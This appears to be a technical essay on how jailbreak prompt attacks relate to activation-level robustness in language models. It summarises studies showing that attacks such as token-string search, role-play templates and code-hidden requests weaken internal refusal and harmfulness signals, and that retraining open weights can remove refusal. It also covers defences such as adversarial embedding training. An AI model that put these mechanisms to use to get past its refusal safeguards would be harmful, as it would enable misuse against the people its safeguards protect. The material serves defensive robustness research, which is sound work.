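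A model can therefore resist attacks made through text without being robust to small perturbations of its activations. Such robustness guarantees resistance to text only if it extends to changes as large as those text can cause. A certified radius of 0.1, for example, may be too small to cover the change from replacing even one token.

An attacker can also add tokens, which a limit on changes to the existing ones doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues added empty positions to harmful prompts and then found refusal-escape directions where they had measured none before. This shows how added positions give an attacker new ways to influence the reply. It doesn't show that a secure model became insecure, because they had defined harmful meaning in a way that made the measure start at zero.

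### Steering can copy a prompt more easily than a prompt can copy steering

An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and an added token has weight 3 and value 6. Together they have weight 4 and an average value of (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5. Changing the request's last token to have weight 4 and value 5 therefore produces the same output as adding the extra token.

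*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proved that a steering vector with this effect exists whenever some direction changes how much attention a token receives without changing the information it passes on. When a later token attends to the same context, the match may become inexact, but the error grows at most in proportion to that token's distance from the set where the match is exact.

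The theorem covers a single layer, with the other activations held fixed, and doesn't limit the length of the steering vector. It shows that an attacker who can set activations can copy the effect of an added token on that layer, but it doesn't show that someone who can only send text can copy a steering vector.

### Successful prompt attacks weaken the refusal signal

Even so, text attacks and internal attacks often affect the same signal. Yu and colleagues applied four kinds of prompt attack to 400 harmful requests in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The attacks used token strings found by search, rewriting by another language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and human-written templates. For the attacks that worked, they calculated the shift in the average activation of the last token in the user's message at each layer, then took the cosine between this shift and the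 reverse of the refusal direction.

The cosines were well above chance for all four attacks, but in thousands of dimensions even a small cosine can be well above chance, because unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. Yu and colleagues got stronger evidence by rerunning the successful attack prompts with each activation's component along the refusal direction reset to its average for the original requests. This almost completely disabled the attacks without making the replies less coherent. If the attacks had not changed that component, resetting it would have had little effect. But the attacks may have weakened refusal only indirectly, by disrupting something earlier, such as the model's recognition of harm.

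*HARC* (2026) measures harmfulness and refusal along separate directions and finds that three attacks affect the two signals differently. A role-play template weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Having another language model rewrite the request weakened the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal became active. Hiding the request in code weakened both. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim of one universal mechanism, although their refusal direction, a difference between averages, may combine the two signals. With the first two attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its reply, too late to stop it.

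*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 in Llama 2 7B and 13B between an attack's success rate and the activations' components along the refusal direction. The p-values are consistent with only five data points, so this is weak support.

Text can also weaken refusal directions that the usual averages miss. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for token strings that would both weaken one of their independent refusal directions and draw out an agreeable answer. The strings greatly reduced that direction's presence in the activations and got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Since the search also rewarded agreeable answers, weakening the direction may not account for all of these successes.

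### Why training on embeddings could help against text

If prompt attacks and internal perturbations weaken the same signals, training against one should help against the other. Fu and Wang's theory describes how this could work in a model simple enough to analyse. Each prompt gives N examples of a linear rule, y = w·x, followed by a new x. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples. The model has an embedding matrix W, which turns each x into Wx, and one layer of attention without the usual softmax step.

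During training, an adversary can move the embedding of each example by up to ε. During testing, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, before the model embeds them. This stands in for an attacker who adds text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved that the error under attack is at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, the bound falls as ε rises.

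In the proof, the theorem's constant equals the variance of the correct answers, which is twice the error of a model that always answers zero. The bound therefore never guarantees that a model does better than one that ignores its prompt.

A larger ε also makes the trained model respond less to its examples. Suppose each x is a single number with variance 1, W leaves it unchanged, and the prompt has many examples. Fu and Wang's formula then gives the trained model's answer as the correct one divided by 1 + ε². The answer is correct at ε = 0, half the correct size at ε = 1, and a tenth of it at ε = 3. Some of the robustness comes from responding less to the input, much as a language model can become robust by refusing more often.

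Another way to improve training may be to make the singular values more equal, which can reduce the fraction in the bound. With ε = 0.5, the fraction is 5.125/0.125, or 41, for singular values of 1.5 and 0.5, but 2/1.0625, or about 1.9, when both are 1. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values and tested it on six chat models. The table shows how often one text attack, a search for harmful strings of tokens, succeeded. It also shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model's ordinary replies to those of an older reference model.

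| Model | Attack success: original | Embedding training | With penalty | Replies preferred: original | Embedding training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
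| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Embedding training made every model more resistant to this attack, but it also made their ordinary replies worse, drastically in Mistral. The penalty restored much of the lost quality in Vicuna but lowered quality further in Llama 3.1. Changing the penalty's strength had no clear effect in the two models where Fu and Wang tried this.

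These experiments don't test the theory's main prediction, because they all used the same ε of 0.05. Fu and Wang's simple model also has nothing like a refusal, and its attacker can only change examples by a limited distance, whereas a real attacker can choose any words. The theorem plausibly explains why embedding training helps against text attacks, but it doesn't predict how much protection a real model will get.

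Yu and colleagues' results against text attacks are more direct evidence. Training models to refuse even with their refusal direction removed reduced the success rate of the token search from 27% to 13% in Llama 3 8B, from 64% to 17% in Mistral 7B and from 61% to 12% in Gemma 7B. Ordinary refusal training left the rates at 28%, 58% and 55%. Some attacks that still worked on Llama made it answer in Italian or slang, which set them apart from the requests used to calculate the refusal direction. LAT also reduced the success of prompt attacks in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. Training on internal perturbations can therefore be worthwhile for a text-only chatbot, even if r(q) stays small.

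### Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model

For an attacker who has downloaded a model, r(q) is only a minor obstacle, because they can also change the weights. Even if the model withstood every perturbation up to a relative size of 0.5 at every layer, the attacker could train it on compliant answers until the boundary moved, and then send harmful requests as ordinary text. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and others that used this kind of malicious retraining to estimate the worst misuse of open-weight models.

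A large r(q) could still make an attack harder, because retraining the model takes more data and computing power than finding a refusal direction. But once someone had retrained it, they could share the new weights with everyone else.

### Where is activation robustness worth having?

Activation robustness protects most directly when outsiders can change a model's activations but not its weights, and the clearest case is a hosted steering service. If a model withstood every perturbation up to 0.2, the provider could safely let customers steer with a strength of up to 0.1. This limit would have to cover the combined effect of all the layers and tokens a customer can change. Without a reliable measurement of r(q), the provider has no principled way to set the limit.

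If a service accepts vectors in place of text, robustness around real prompts helps only if the server also rejects vectors that are far from those that real inputs produce. Otherwise, a customer can send any vector, however far it is from a real embedding. For text, the server could replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding, which would probably undo the small changes in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. This wouldn't work for images, because their vectors need not be close to any token's embedding.

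Robustness also helps against accidents. Storing a model's weights less precisely to compress it changes its activations slightly, and so does steering it for a harmless purpose. These changes aren't chosen to weaken refusal, so even a modest margin could prevent most failures. Suppose the refusal boundary is flat, the model's width is 4,096, and the change is random with a relative size of 0.5. The change would cross a boundary 0.02 away about 0.5% of the time, and one 0.05 away less than once in a billion times. A steering vector that happens to point against refusal could still cross that margin easily, so developers would need to test each vector they use.
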